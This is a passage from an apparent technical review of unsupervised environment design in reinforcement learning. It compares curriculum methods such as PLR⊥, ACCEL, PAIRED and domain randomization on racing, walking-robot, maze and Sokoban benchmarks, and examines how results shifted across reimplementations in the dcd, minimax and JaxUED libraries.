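| PLR⊥ | 534 | 525 | 563 |
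| PLR | 408 | 395 | 454 |
| DR | 341 | 340 | 357 |
| REPAIRED | 293 | 293 | 306 |
| PAIRED | 19 | 27 | 21 |

(The published means differ slightly from the averages of the published rows, which come to 531 for PLR⊥ and 26 for PAIRED.)

PLR⊥ had a higher mean return than DR on every circuit, with leads ranging from 91 points in the Netherlands to 292 in Bahrain. The evidence that UED beats DR is therefore more consistent here than in the mazes, where PLR⊥'s lead came almost entirely from winding corridors.

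On average, cars trained with either method left part of the road uncovered. The time penalty is at most 0.1 times the step limit, so a mean return of 534 implies that the PLR⊥ cars covered between 53% and 73% of the road on average, compared with 34% to 54% for DR (own calculation).

The racing results are also better evidence than the maze results that PLR⊥ beats plain PLR. In the mazes, PLR⊥ needed twice as many training steps as PLR before its advantage became statistically significant. On the racing circuits, it scored 126 points more than PLR after the same number of steps and half as many updates (p < 0.001). The published error margins are 7 points for PLR⊥ and 12 for PLR. They are labeled standard deviations in the main text and standard errors in the table's caption, but the gap is large either way.

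### Why DR did well and PAIRED did badly

The car earns reward for each new segment of track it reaches, so it can learn to drive on almost any random track, whereas an attempt at a hard maze may earn no reward. Jiang and colleagues give this dense reward and the occasional hairpins in random tracks as reasons for DR's moderate success. The dense reward leaves less room for a teacher to improve results, although PLR⊥ still added nearly 200 points.

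PAIRED failed for a different reason. Its generator found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, which produced a large difference between the two students' returns. Training on those tracks taught the protagonist to drive in a way that worked badly even on simple roads. The generator could then get a large difference without building anything difficult, and its tracks gradually became easier. By the end of training, the protagonist could no longer drive the game's original tracks, which are simpler than the Formula One circuits.

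The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how good the antagonist is, and here a large estimate coincided with a bad curriculum. REPAIRED closed most of the gap between PAIRED and domain randomization (DR) but still scored below DR.

### The tuning circuits

Jiang and colleagues chose their settings by average return over three seeds on the Italy, Singapore and Germany circuits. As with the mazes, these circuits also count towards the published mean, so the table above separates them from the rest.

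Leaving out the three circuits used for tuning changes the result little. PLR⊥ leads DR by 206 points on those three and by 186 on the other 17. The 17 are distinct real layouts, unlike the rotated labyrinths in the maze suite, so this check is more convincing. But all the circuits share the same car, physics and road surface, so settings that suit the game in general would help on all of them.

PLR and DR did not receive equal tuning. The search for PLR's replay settings covered 96 combinations if the team tried them all (own calculation), and DR has no such settings. But the team chose the settings of the underlying learning algorithm by training an agent with DR, then used them for every method. Those settings should suit DR at least as well as the other methods and so partly offset the imbalance.

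### The comparison with AttentionAgent

Jiang and colleagues also report that PLR⊥ beats AttentionAgent, a 2020 system that was then the state of the art on CarRacing. AttentionAgent's policy uses self-attention to pick out the important parts of the image, and its developers trained it by evolution, with a population of 256 agents and 8.2 billion steps. PLR⊥ scored 534 to AttentionAgent's 477, using less than 0.25% as many steps.

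Repeating that training would have been very expensive, so the team tested the only set of weights that AttentionAgent's developers had released. The comparison is therefore between ten PLR⊥ runs and one AttentionAgent run, and it can't show how much AttentionAgent's score would vary between training runs. The single run beat the PLR⊥ average on 10 of the 20 circuits, including Monaco by 835 to 486. On the United States circuit it scored −192 while PLR⊥ averaged 381, and that circuit accounts for more than half of PLR⊥'s total lead (own calculation).

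Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain over AttentionAgent purely to the curriculum. That is a fair explanation of the difference between PLR⊥ and DR, which use the same network and learning algorithm. But AttentionAgent differs in both, and its developers did not train it on the twelve-point tracks. The comparison still shows that a curriculum can raise an ordinary agent from well below AttentionAgent's average to about the same level or slightly above, with a small fraction of the training.

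### Later racing experiments

No known independent study set out to check the 2021 ranking. Several later papers use the same game, but each has a different purpose.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) tries to fix PAIRED with behaviour cloning, which trains one student to imitate the other. It tested its agents on the Formula One circuits with ten seeds. Four of its authors also wrote the 2021 paper, so its results are not an independent check.

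*Generalization through Diversity* comes from a different group and ran each method ten times, but it used only three of the circuits and one plain track. DR and PLR⊥ both came close to the optimum on the Italy circuit. In 2021 they had been 164 points apart there, so that gap may depend on details of the training.

Teoh and colleagues come closest to a full rerun. They trained DR, PAIRED, PLR⊥ and others for about 5.5 million steps and tested them on all 20 circuits. Their own method, which adds a novelty score to PLR⊥, matched or beat the best of the other methods on every circuit. This does not confirm PLR⊥'s lead over DR, because the result would hold whichever of the two did better.

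In their experiment, adding novelty halved the weight on estimated regret, yet the stored tracks had as much estimated regret as before, or slightly more. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the agent predicts its returns poorly in unfamiliar situations, and the regret score is calculated from these prediction errors. A track can therefore score highly partly because it is new to the agent, even if the agent does not drive it especially badly.

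*Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) compares other curricula on CarRacing, with five seeds and 500 test environments. Random training averaged 557, a hand-made curriculum 617 and a self-paced method, which adapts the training distribution as the agent improves, 528. The five self-paced runs ranged from 214 to 746, so these averages do not establish a ranking, but they suggest that random training remains hard to beat in this game. The wide range also suggests that using ten runs per method in 2021 was a sensible precaution.

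### Terrain for a two-legged robot

BipedalWalker is a two-dimensional simulation of a two-legged robot. The agent receives 24 numbers, including joint angles, ground contacts and distance readings, and controls four motors. It earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. Crossing the whole terrain typically earns more than 300 points.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* describes each terrain by eight numbers and a random seed. Stump height, stair height and pit width each have a minimum and a maximum, and the seed determines the exact obstacles within those ranges. The other two numbers set how many steps a staircase has and how rough the ground is. ACCEL starts with nearly flat terrain and changes up to three values in each edit.

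| Feature | ACCEL's easy start | Size of one change | Maximum in training | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Stair height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Steps per staircase | 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Pit width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 5 |
| Roughness | Random, up to 0.6 | Random, up to 0.6 | 10 | 5 |

Four of the six tests each isolate one kind of obstacle, set at about half its training maximum or a little less. These terrains are within the range of Θ, unlike the Formula One circuits, but random sampling would rarely produce, for example, one with stumps and almost nothing else. The theory predicts that a minimax regret policy should do better than DR on such levels. The other two tests are the game's standard terrain, called Basic here, and its difficult version, Hardcore, which mixes obstacles.

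The 2022 results below are mean returns over ten runs of 30,000 updates, with 100 attempts at each test.

| Test | PAIRED | DR | PLR⊥ | ACCEL, random start | ACCEL, easy start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 207 | 262 | 304 | 317 | 318 |
| Hardcore | −47 | 24 | 83 | 163 | 236 |
| Stairs | −27 | 23 | 48 | 59 | 92 |
| Pits | −68 | 11 | 46 | 50 | 133 |
| Stumps | −76 | −5 | 8 | 45 | 189 |
| Roughness | −5 | 52 | 127 | 212 | 249 |
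| Mean | −3 | 61 | 103 | 141 | 203 |

ACCEL with an easy start scored highest on every test, and PAIRED scored lowest. PLR⊥ always beat DR, though both averaged close to zero on stumps.

ACCEL's agent scored 236 on Hardcore without training on it, almost the same as the 239 reached by an ordinary agent trained directly on Hardcore for a billion steps. Neither agent solved Hardcore by the usual standard, a mean return of 300.

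The 2022 paper reports that ACCEL reached close to 75% of optimal performance, measured by the interquartile mean over the five tests other than Basic. The plain average over those tests is about 60% of a 300-point return for ACCEL, 21% for PLR⊥ and 7% for DR (own calculation). ACCEL's plain average includes the stairs, where it still did badly.

A second experiment in the paper removed stairs from the training parameters, so that the stairs test fell outside Θ, and trained ten agents per method for 50,000 updates. ACCEL solved the stairs test in 12% of attempts and PLR⊥ in 2%. On random terrain that combined high stumps, wide pits and very rough ground, the solve rates were 12% and 1%. On pits, ACCEL had only a narrow lead over ALP-GMM, with solve rates of 61% and 58%. ALP-GMM is an older curriculum method that favours terrain where the agent's performance is changing quickly.

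### How much came from the easy start

Editing alone raises the mean from 103 with PLR⊥ to 141. The easy start adds another 62 points, more than half of the total gain. On pits, editing alone makes almost no difference.

Results with the random start also varied widely between runs. The standard error on stumps was 50 points, which for ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 158 (own calculation). Some runs must have learned to clear the stumps while others kept failing.

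The likely reason is that most random terrain in this Θ is too hard for a beginner. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* suggests that agents on such terrain may learn to brace themselves against falling, which avoids the 100-point penalty, and never learn to walk forward. Starting on easy terrain avoids this problem. But DR and PLR⊥ did not get the same easy start in the experiments, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the easy start and how much from choosing levels by regret. Gilewicz and colleagues later studied this question with four-legged robots.

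### Later runs on the same terrain

In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) independently checked the walking results by rerunning DR, PLR and ACCEL with five seeds and 20,000 updates, using settings from the 2022 paper. They tested the agents on the same six kinds of terrain and on 1,000 terrains drawn at random from Θ. They also repeated the random test with narrower limits, because much of the full range is impossible to cross.

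| Method | Mean return, 2022 | Mean return, 2026 | Random terrain solved, full range | Random terrain solved, narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 61 | 67 | 1% | 4% |
| PLR⊥ in 2022, PLR in 2026 | 103 | 103 | 2% | 10% |
| ACCEL | 203 | 152 | 4% | 28% |
| PATH | – | 246 | 11% | 55% |

DR, PLR and ACCEL ranked in the same order on all six tests and on random terrain. Liu and Chen had no reason to overstate ACCEL's results, since it was the strongest rival to their own method, PATH. The random terrain is especially informative because it favours DR, yet DR still came last. The advantage of the other methods therefore does not depend on which obstacles someone picked for the test.

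ACCEL still beat PLR, but by 49 points instead of 100, and on pits the two scored 39 and 38. Shorter training probably explains only part of the smaller lead. In Liu and Chen's experiments, ACCEL had reached 142 after 10,000 updates, and the next 10,000 added only 10 points.

All these comparisons give each method the same number of updates, but PLR and ACCEL run extra simulations to score levels. Liu and Chen report that each run took about 160 hours with PLR or ACCEL and 60 with DR. With equal computing time, DR could have trained more than twice as long, though it would probably not have caught up. It scored 52 after 10,000 updates and 67 after 20,000, and the 2022 agents had reached only 61 after 30,000.

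PATH's results add to the evidence about easy starts. PATH trains an agent on chains of terrain in which each step makes some obstacle harder. The agent moves to the next step once its return reaches 150, and PATH drops the chain if the agent hasn't succeeded after 20 rounds of training on the same terrain. PATH picks chains at random for the first 8,000 updates and then favours terrain with high estimated regret, which improved the final results. When Liu and Chen replaced half of the steps in the chains with jumps to random terrain, the mean after 10,000 updates fell from 198 to 139, about level with ACCEL. A gradual rise in difficulty thus accounts for a good part of PATH's advantage, but someone has to specify which changes make terrain harder.

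Teoh and colleagues also trained agents on this terrain, with five runs of 30,000 updates. ACCEL with their novelty score added beat the original on five tests and matched it on roughness. But it averaged only about 55% of the optimum, even though the average included the easy Basic terrain. The original ACCEL scored lower still, well short of the 75% reported in 2022 after the same number of updates.

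The two teams also describe ACCEL's curriculum differently. In 2022, in the version with five parameters, the share of extremely challenging terrain among ACCEL's stored levels grew during training. Teoh and colleagues used the version with eight parameters and found that the levels ACCEL replayed were mostly easy or moderate, which they blame for its weaker results. ACCEL may therefore find hard terrain readily in a small Θ and get stuck on easier terrain in a larger one.

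## How the choice of training levels changes the ranking

On the walking terrain, ACCEL's curriculum seemed to depend on how many parameters defined Θ. The mazes are a simpler example, where the wall budget alone may have determined which method won. This budget is the maximum number of walls that a random or learned generator may place, and a researcher sets it before training. It matters most for DR, which cannot pick out the interesting mazes if most random ones are dull.

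### The wall budget

In 2020, PAIRED's generator could place up to 50 walls, but according to Jiang and colleagues, the DR agents it beat trained on mazes with at most 25. Dennis and colleagues do not state the limit for DR. The later account is probably correct, since Michael Dennis was joint first author of both papers. It also fits the 2020 paper's description of one of its easy tests, a maze with 50 scattered walls, as outside the range of wall counts the agents met in training.

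When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 50 walls, PAIRED did worse than DR. It also did worse when both had 25.

| Experiments | PAIRED's budget | DR's budget | Better on the test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 | 25 | PAIRED |
| 2021 | 50 | 50 | DR |
| 2021 | 25 | 25 | DR |

In these three comparisons, PAIRED led only where it had twice DR's budget. The budget may not fully explain this lead, because the 2021 agents could also see further and the 2020 PAIRED agents had trained for 3 billion steps, twelve times as long as in the main 2021 comparison. Repeating the 2020 comparison in the 2021 code, with the same unequal budgets, would isolate the effect of the budget.

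Extra walls plausibly help DR because they make random mazes look more like designed ones. Random placement sometimes picks the same tile twice, so 50 attempts fill about 43 of the 169 tiles and 25 attempts fill about 23. The chance that the tiles on both sides of the agent are walls, as in a corridor, is about 7% with 50 attempts and 2% with 25 (own calculation, ignoring the outer wall). With 50 attempts, DR agents therefore get more than three times as much practice in corridor-like spots. Dennis and colleagues credited PAIRED's success to a generator that learned to build corridors, but some of that advantage may have come from having more walls.

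With 50 walls and about 500 million training steps, DR and all the replay methods solved most of the test mazes almost every time, over ten runs each. The exceptions were Maze and PerfectMaze, where the methods scored about the same. Jiang and colleagues concluded that 50 walls made the problem too simple for comparing methods. They used 25 walls for their main results and reported the 50-wall results in an appendix.

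The wall budget also affected how much PAIRED's generator depended on an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. The generator did equally well with or without an LSTM when the budget was 50 walls, but struggled to learn without one when it was 25.

### Too easy, or no need for a teacher?

Jiang and colleagues had a good reason to switch to 25 walls, because a benchmark that every method passes cannot be used to rank the methods. But they chose that setting because the methods differed there, so the size of the difference is a poor guide to how much UED helps in other settings.

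They attribute this to a ceiling effect, arguing that the test mazes were too easy for agents trained with 50 walls to reveal any advantage of UED. If so, the advantage should reappear when the same agents face harder mazes, and it should also appear earlier in training, before scores reach the ceiling.

Alternatively, UED may mainly make up for poor random levels. If so, a teacher would add little once random mazes contain enough corridors. The gap between UED and DR should then shrink as the random mazes improve, even on tests that no method has mastered, and giving DR a better wall budget should help about as much as adding a teacher.

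The results on Maze and PerfectMaze favour the alternative. Scores on both were below the ceiling, yet the methods still scored about the same. But these are only two mazes, and in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, PLR⊥ clearly beat DR in the 51×51 mazes, which points the other way. However, if every number of walls from 0 to 60 was equally likely in that paper's training, the average was 30 walls, closer to the 25-wall setting than to the 50-wall one.

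A better test would train DR and PLR⊥ in the same code with several wall budgets, such as 10, 25, 50 and 75. The test mazes would need to be hard enough that no method came close to solving them all. A lead for PLR⊥ at every budget would support the ceiling explanation, while a lead that faded as the budget grew would support the alternative. JaxUED, a later rewrite of the code, adds results at 25 walls. Gilewicz and colleagues include a similar control in their robot benchmark, with DR on easy terrain and on mixed terrain.

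The test should also include DR with its best budget, chosen on separate validation mazes. In the 2021 experiments, 250 million steps took about 40 hours with DR, 100 with PLR and 160 with PAIRED. A researcher could train DR with two different budgets in the time of one PLR run, or with four in the time of one PAIRED run (own calculation). If the best of these matched PLR⊥, the teacher's only benefit would be removing the need to choose a budget.

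Jiang and colleagues instead argue from the same results that the strong effect of the wall budget shows how important it is to adapt the training distribution, which replay does automatically. This argument is stronger when there are many parameters to set. Trying four wall budgets is easy, but the walking terrain has eight parameters, and trying four values for each would mean 65,536 combinations. The argument is also stronger when nobody has validation levels that resemble the eventual task.

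### How the generator builds a level

Two generators may both be able to produce the same maze but differ greatly in how easily they learn to do so. Dennis and colleagues tried two ways of building mazes.

Their published results use the version in which the generator picks a tile for each object in turn. In the other version, it goes through the grid from top to bottom and left to right, placing a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing on each tile. If it places the agent or goal a second time, that object moves to the new tile. This version allows more mazes because it has no limit of 50 walls.

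The tile-by-tile version did far worse. The mazes its agents solved had an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the other version. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an untrained generator working tile by tile is more likely to build impossible mazes, which give it no reward to learn from.

The rule for moving objects suggests another possible reason. Suppose an untrained generator chooses each of the four options equally often. Only the last placement of the agent and of the goal counts, and both usually come near the end of the grid. In about 95% of mazes, both would end up in the bottom row, and on average they would be only four tiles apart in the order of filling (own calculation). The generator would therefore start with very short or blocked routes, and would have to learn to stop moving the agent and goal before it could build a long route.

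Both explanations concern where the generator starts rather than what Θ contains. The minimax regret theorem holds wherever the generator starts, but in practice the starting point can determine whether training makes progress. Dennis and colleagues therefore advise designers to check that an untrained generator can produce solvable levels. They also tuned the choice between the two versions, so PAIRED's published results come from the version that worked better.

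### When a curriculum moves away from the target

DR can be a poor way to find useful levels, but if it samples from the distribution that the agent will face, it at least keeps each kind of level at the right frequency. A curriculum changes those frequencies on purpose. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, worked out when this does harm. Let τ be everything the agent has seen and done so far in an episode. The expected value of following policy π from that point is

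V(π | τ) ∝ Σ over θ of P(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π | τ, θ),

where P(θ) is how often level θ comes up. If τ rules out every level but one, changing the frequencies has no effect on the best action. If several levels are still possible, the frequencies determine how much weight each deserves, and a curriculum that changes them can teach the agent the wrong action. This can happen in ordinary mazes, where an agent that cannot see the goal has to search the places where goals are most often found.

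In their simplest experiment, an agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and earns a reward of 3, while the banana is correct in 30% and earns 10. Always eating the banana is best, averaging 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple. But if apple levels make up more than 77% of a curriculum, the apple becomes the better choice.

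PLR⊥ did worst in this task over ten runs. Its curriculum kept switching which fruit was usually correct, because regret was high on levels where the correct fruit was the one the agent had learned to avoid. DR kept each fruit correct at its true frequency, but its agent had trouble learning to get through the rooms, and its return levelled off at about 1.0. The best results came from a version of PLR⊥ that chose the number of rooms freely but always kept each fruit correct at its true frequency.

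PLR⊥'s failure here comes more from the training process than from the minimax regret objective. An agent that reached the minimax regret equilibrium would pick the banana 77% of the time and earn about 2.8 on average, close to the best possible 3.0 (own calculation, ignoring the difficulty of reaching the fruit).

Drawing the hidden part of each level at its true frequency is simple, but it prevents the curriculum from giving extra practice in rare conditions. The same team proposed SAMPLR to allow this extra practice without distorting what the agent learns. They tested it on a racing track where invisible ice leaves some segments without grip.

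1. PLR⊥ picks a track to replay, possibly one with an unusual amount of ice.
2. At each step, the program calculates how likely ice is, given what has happened to the car so far and how common ice really is.
3. A second simulator copies the exact state of the car and redraws the ice using those probabilities.
4. The agent learns from what its action leads to in the second simulator.

The curriculum can still send the car into rare situations, but the consequences the car learns from occur at realistic rates. The method requires the true distribution of ice and a simulator that can be reset to any state.

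On average, about 6% of track segments were icy in the true distribution. The table shows mean returns on the 20 Formula One circuits over ten runs. "Fixed ice rate" means PLR⊥ with ice always drawn from the true distribution.

| Ice on the test circuits | DR | PLR⊥ | PLR⊥, fixed ice rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of segments | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
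| 40% of segments | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of segments | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of segments | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

PLR⊥ had beaten DR on all 20 dry circuits, but it scored below DR at every level of ice. On the true distribution the difference was 38 points, with a standard error of about 31 (own calculation), so that result alone doesn't show that PLR⊥ was worse. Correcting the ice rate raised PLR⊥'s score by 75 points. SAMPLR matched that score and did better than the other methods when there was much more ice than usual.

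PLR⊥ showed its agents too little ice, although one might expect a teacher looking for hard levels to choose too much and make the agent overcautious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dry tracks had higher scores because cars can earn more on them and regret grows with the available return.

The comparison with the dry circuits is limited because the two sets of experiments must differ in more than the ice. DR scored 581 with some ice, far above the 341 it scored in 2021 with none.

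A researcher often has examples of the target levels but doesn't know their exact distribution. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) studies this case using mazes that contain moss and lava. In the target mazes, moss tends to be near the goal and lava tends to be far from it, so an agent that sees only the adjacent tiles should follow the moss. Θ also contains mazes where this pattern doesn't hold. An agent that has to cope with all of Θ is right not to rely on moss, but this makes it worse at the target task.

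Their method, also called DRED, trains a generative model on 512 target mazes and creates new mazes by blending the model's compressed descriptions of two existing ones. A level-replay curriculum draws mostly on the original mazes at first and more on the generated ones later.

The experiment used five seeds and 27,000 updates per method. On 2,048 new target mazes, DRED earned about 1.2 times the return of the next best method. On 448 unusual mazes that still followed the moss rule, it solved twice as many as DR, the next best method. On 216 mazes with nine times the area, it solved three times as many as the next best method.

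DR, PLR⊥ and ACCEL did badly on the new target mazes and also on the original 512, so overfitting to a few levels can't explain their low scores. Garcin and colleagues measure the shift as

ShiftGap = Σ P(i) · V(i) − (1/N) · Σ V(i),

the agent's average return on levels as the curriculum samples them, minus its average on N target levels sampled equally. They found that UED methods generally had larger gaps than DRED.

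DRED did better than these methods partly because they never saw the 512 example mazes. Garcin and colleagues also gave ACCEL those mazes as a starting point, but its random edits soon produced mazes that no longer followed the moss rule. A version that made the same edits but kept returning to the original mazes early in training did much better, second only to DRED. The curriculum therefore had to keep using the target levels, not just start from them.

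Garcin and colleagues designed this Θ so that drift would hurt the agent's performance. But they found a similar problem in Miner, one of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark, where the curriculum only chose among existing levels. Adding training levels improved test scores when the agent sampled them evenly. With prioritised replay, test scores did not improve, even though the agent did well on the levels the curriculum favoured.

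### Larger mazes, and mazes with a key

In large environments, useful levels may be too rare to find by random sampling. Mead and colleagues tested this by adding a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random layouts, the agent can go round the door and doesn't need the key, but all the test mazes require it.

The DEGen method builds the maze while the student explores it. Whenever the student's view includes tiles that do not exist yet, the teacher fills them in before the student moves. The teacher gets credit soon after each choice instead of one score for the whole maze, and it does not generate areas that the student never sees.

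They also propose a new estimate of regret, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). Throughout an episode, the student's network predicts the total reward. MNA compares the highest prediction over a stretch of steps with the prediction at the end of that stretch, then averages the drops over the episode. If the prediction rises to 0.8 and later falls to 0.2, the drop of 0.6 suggests that a better policy could have earned more. The estimate is zero for a level the student has never solved, so impossible mazes don't score highly.

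The older estimates, positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), both tend to favour levels that the agent already solves often. PVL averages the amounts by which the agent did better than predicted, and MaxMC compares the predictions with the best return achieved on the level so far.

The table gives mean solve rates on eight test mazes over eight runs. The sizes are those of the training mazes.

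| Method and regret estimate | No key, 13×13 | Key, 13×13 | Key, 17×17 | Key, 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 0.76 | 0.52 | – | – |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | – | – |
| PLR, PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | – | – |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | – | – |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | – | – |
| PLR, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

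Adding a key to the mazes reversed the ranking of DR and PLR with MaxMC. PLR scored slightly higher without the key, but solved 29% with it, compared with 52% for DR. Few random mazes require a key. DR still samples them at their natural rate, while a replay method with a poor regret estimate can fail to select them. When PLR used MNA instead of MaxMC, it solved 84%. A teacher can therefore help more when random levels are poor, but only if its score identifies the useful ones.

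Maze size also changed the order of the replay methods. With MNA, ACCEL was ahead of PLR in the 13×13 key mazes but behind it at 17×17 and 21×21. DEGen's lead over ACCEL grew from 0.03 at 13×13 to 0.21 at 17×17 and 0.49 at 21×21. Its lead over PLR fell from 0.09 to 0.01 and then rose to 0.37 across the same sizes. The claim that DEGen handles larger mazes better therefore rests largely on the 21×21 results.

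The experiment does not show how the gap between UED and DR changes with size, because Mead and colleagues ran neither DR nor SFL on the two larger maze sizes. At those sizes they also halved the number of updates, from 30,000 to 15,000, and lowered the learning rate, so the fall in scores from 13×13 to 17×17 may not be due to size alone. Comparing 17×17 with 21×21 isolates the effect of size better, since both used the same settings. In the 13×13 key mazes, DEGen runs took about 26 hours, against 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL, so the replay methods could have run about four times as many updates in the same time.

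Part of DEGen's success comes from building the maze gradually. Agents trained with a learned generator that also used MNA but laid out the whole maze in advance solved only 34% of attempts without a key and 8% with one.

The ranking changed again in a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto storage squares. Most random levels can't be solved, because one unreachable box makes a level impossible. DR solved none of the 20 test puzzles, and SFL solved 2% of attempts. ACCEL with MaxMC did best at 51%, compared with 49% for DEGen and 21% for ACCEL with MNA. ACCEL's edits could add or remove a box together with its storage square, which let difficulty rise in small steps. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better than MNA where many of the solvable random levels are already difficult.

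## What happened when the code was rewritten

Changing the training mazes can reverse the ranking of two methods, and so can changing the code. The reference code for maze experiments used to be dcd, a library that Jiang and colleagues released in 2021 along with PLR⊥. Two teams have since rewritten the methods in JAX, a framework that runs whole training loops on graphics processors. *minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) presented a library of the same name, and *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024) presented a second library made of short files that researchers can easily modify. PLR⊥'s lead over DR grew in the first rewrite and disappeared in the second.

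Neither team was fully independent of the original work. Minqi Jiang led both the 2021 paper and the minimax library, and Jakob Foerster worked on both the 2021 paper and JaxUED.

### From weeks to hours

dcd simulates mazes on ordinary processors and updates the agent's network on a graphics processor. In the minimax library both happen on the graphics processor, which can simulate many mazes at once. With 1,024 mazes in parallel, the old simulator managed 16,000 steps a second and the new one 2 million. With 32 mazes, the usual number in training, the speeds were 12,000 and 76,000.

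The faster simulator explains only part of the time saved. At 12,000 steps a second, the old simulator would need about 6 hours for a run of 246 million steps (own calculation), but a DR run in dcd took 63 hours. Running the network and passing data between processors probably took most of the remaining time. JAX compiles this work into a single program.

| Method | dcd, hours per run | minimax library | JaxUED |
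|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 63 | 3 | 1.5 |
| PLR⊥ | 119 | 5 | 1.0 |
| ACCEL | 104 | 4 | 1.0 |
| PAIRED | 426 | 7 | 1.7 |

These times are a rough guide, because JaxUED ran on a different graphics processor and its PAIRED runs had half as many steps. But the difference is large enough to change which experiments a small group can run. Ten runs of all four methods would take about 7,100 hours in dcd, or nearly 300 days on one processor, compared with 190 hours in the minimax library and 52 in JaxUED (own calculation).

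### Three libraries, one test suite

The minimax library reproduces the earlier papers' hand-designed test mazes, and Coward and colleagues used its version to compare all three libraries. The table shows mean solve rates, which both papers describe as averages over ten runs. The minimax library has two rows because its published results changed.

| Library | DR | PAIRED | PLR⊥ | ACCEL | PLR⊥ minus DR |
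|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dcd | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | +0.09 |
| minimax library, as quoted in 2024 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | +0.15 |
| minimax library, later version | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.83 | +0.27 |
| JaxUED | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.72 | −0.03 |

In the later version of the minimax library's results, the gap between PLR⊥ and DR is three times as wide as in dcd, because PLR⊥ gained 0.11 and DR lost 0.07. Jiang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that their new implementations match or exceed the old ones, but the new DR scores lower, which makes every teacher look better by comparison.

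In JaxUED, DR scored higher than in either of the other libraries and PLR⊥ scored lower. ACCEL's lead over DR shrank to 0.03. Coward and colleagues concluded that DR is competitive with the best UED methods, contrary to earlier papers. PAIRED's position against DR is no more stable: it was behind in dcd, ahead in the minimax library and behind again in JaxUED. (How much of this could be chance depends on how widely runs vary.)

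The 2026 results of Mead and colleagues fall between those of the two rewrites. In their mazes without a key, PLR led DR by 0.07 when it used the same regret estimate as both rewrites.

### Where the dcd row comes from

The dcd figures match results from earlier papers. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reported 62% for DR and 71% for PLR⊥ in 2022. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* reported the other two figures with the same error margins, 0.52 ± 0.13 for a re-tuned PAIRED and 0.75 ± 0.03 for ACCEL. The minimax library's table was therefore probably assembled from published numbers, at least for the solve rates.

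If so, the row mixes different kinds of result. The 2022 figures and the PAIRED figure come from five runs each, although the table's caption gives ten. The PAIRED margin is a standard error, but the caption describes all the margins as standard deviations.

The two earlier papers also tested their agents differently. The 2022 team ran test episodes in several parallel processes, and the 2023 team points out that this favours short episodes. A successful attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, while a failed one lasts the full 250 steps. If the program stops after the first 100 episodes to finish, it therefore collects too many successes.

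In an extreme case, the bias can be very large. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, always in 50 steps, and 100 processes start together. By step 200, about 94 episodes have finished, all of them successes, because no failure can finish before step 250 (own calculation). With a few processes, the bias would be much smaller.

The 2023 team ran test episodes one after another to avoid this. ACCEL then solved 61% of attempts in one set of five runs and 75% in a set of ten, compared with 90% in 2022. Nobody has measured how much of this drop came from the testing procedure. But if the dcd row combines the two papers, its DR and PLR⊥ scores may be inflated relative to its ACCEL score.

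### The results that changed between versions

Coward and colleagues quote 0.70 for PLR⊥ and 0.73 for ACCEL in the minimax library. The later version of that library's paper gives 0.82 and 0.83. The DR and PAIRED results, including their error margins, are the same in both, so the revision affected only the replay methods.

The same pattern appears in a second set of experiments, in which Jiang and colleagues replaced the agent's LSTM, its memory component, with a newer one called S5. With S5, PLR⊥'s score rose from 0.66 in the quoted figures to 0.68 in the later version, and ACCEL's rose from 0.72 to 0.74. The scores for DR and PAIRED again did not change.

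The later version does not list the changes behind the new scores. Better settings or corrections to the replay code could have raised them, but neither obviously explains why the gain was five or six times as large with an LSTM as with S5.

After the revision, JaxUED appears to reproduce earlier work less closely. Its PLR⊥ result of 0.66 is 0.04 below the figure available to Coward and colleagues, but 0.16 below the later one. Their statement that JaxUED reproduces earlier results was reasonable for the numbers they quoted, but it no longer holds for the minimax library's PLR⊥ and ACCEL results.

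### What counts as a step

Papers often describe two methods as having the same training budget when one of them had twice as much experience. In all three libraries, the usual round of training runs 32 mazes in parallel for 256 steps each, or 8,192 steps in total. DR updates its policy after every round, so 30,000 updates take

30,000 × 256 × 32 = 245.76 million steps.

Other methods need more steps for each update, because PLR⊥ and ACCEL play some levels only to score them, and PAIRED has two students.

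Coward and colleagues count all of these steps except those the PAIRED generator takes to build a maze. The next table applies their rule, with replay rates of 0.5 for PLR⊥ and 0.8 for ACCEL (own calculation).

| Method | Rounds of simulation per update | Updates in 245.76M steps | Steps for 30,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 1 | 30,000 | 245.76M |
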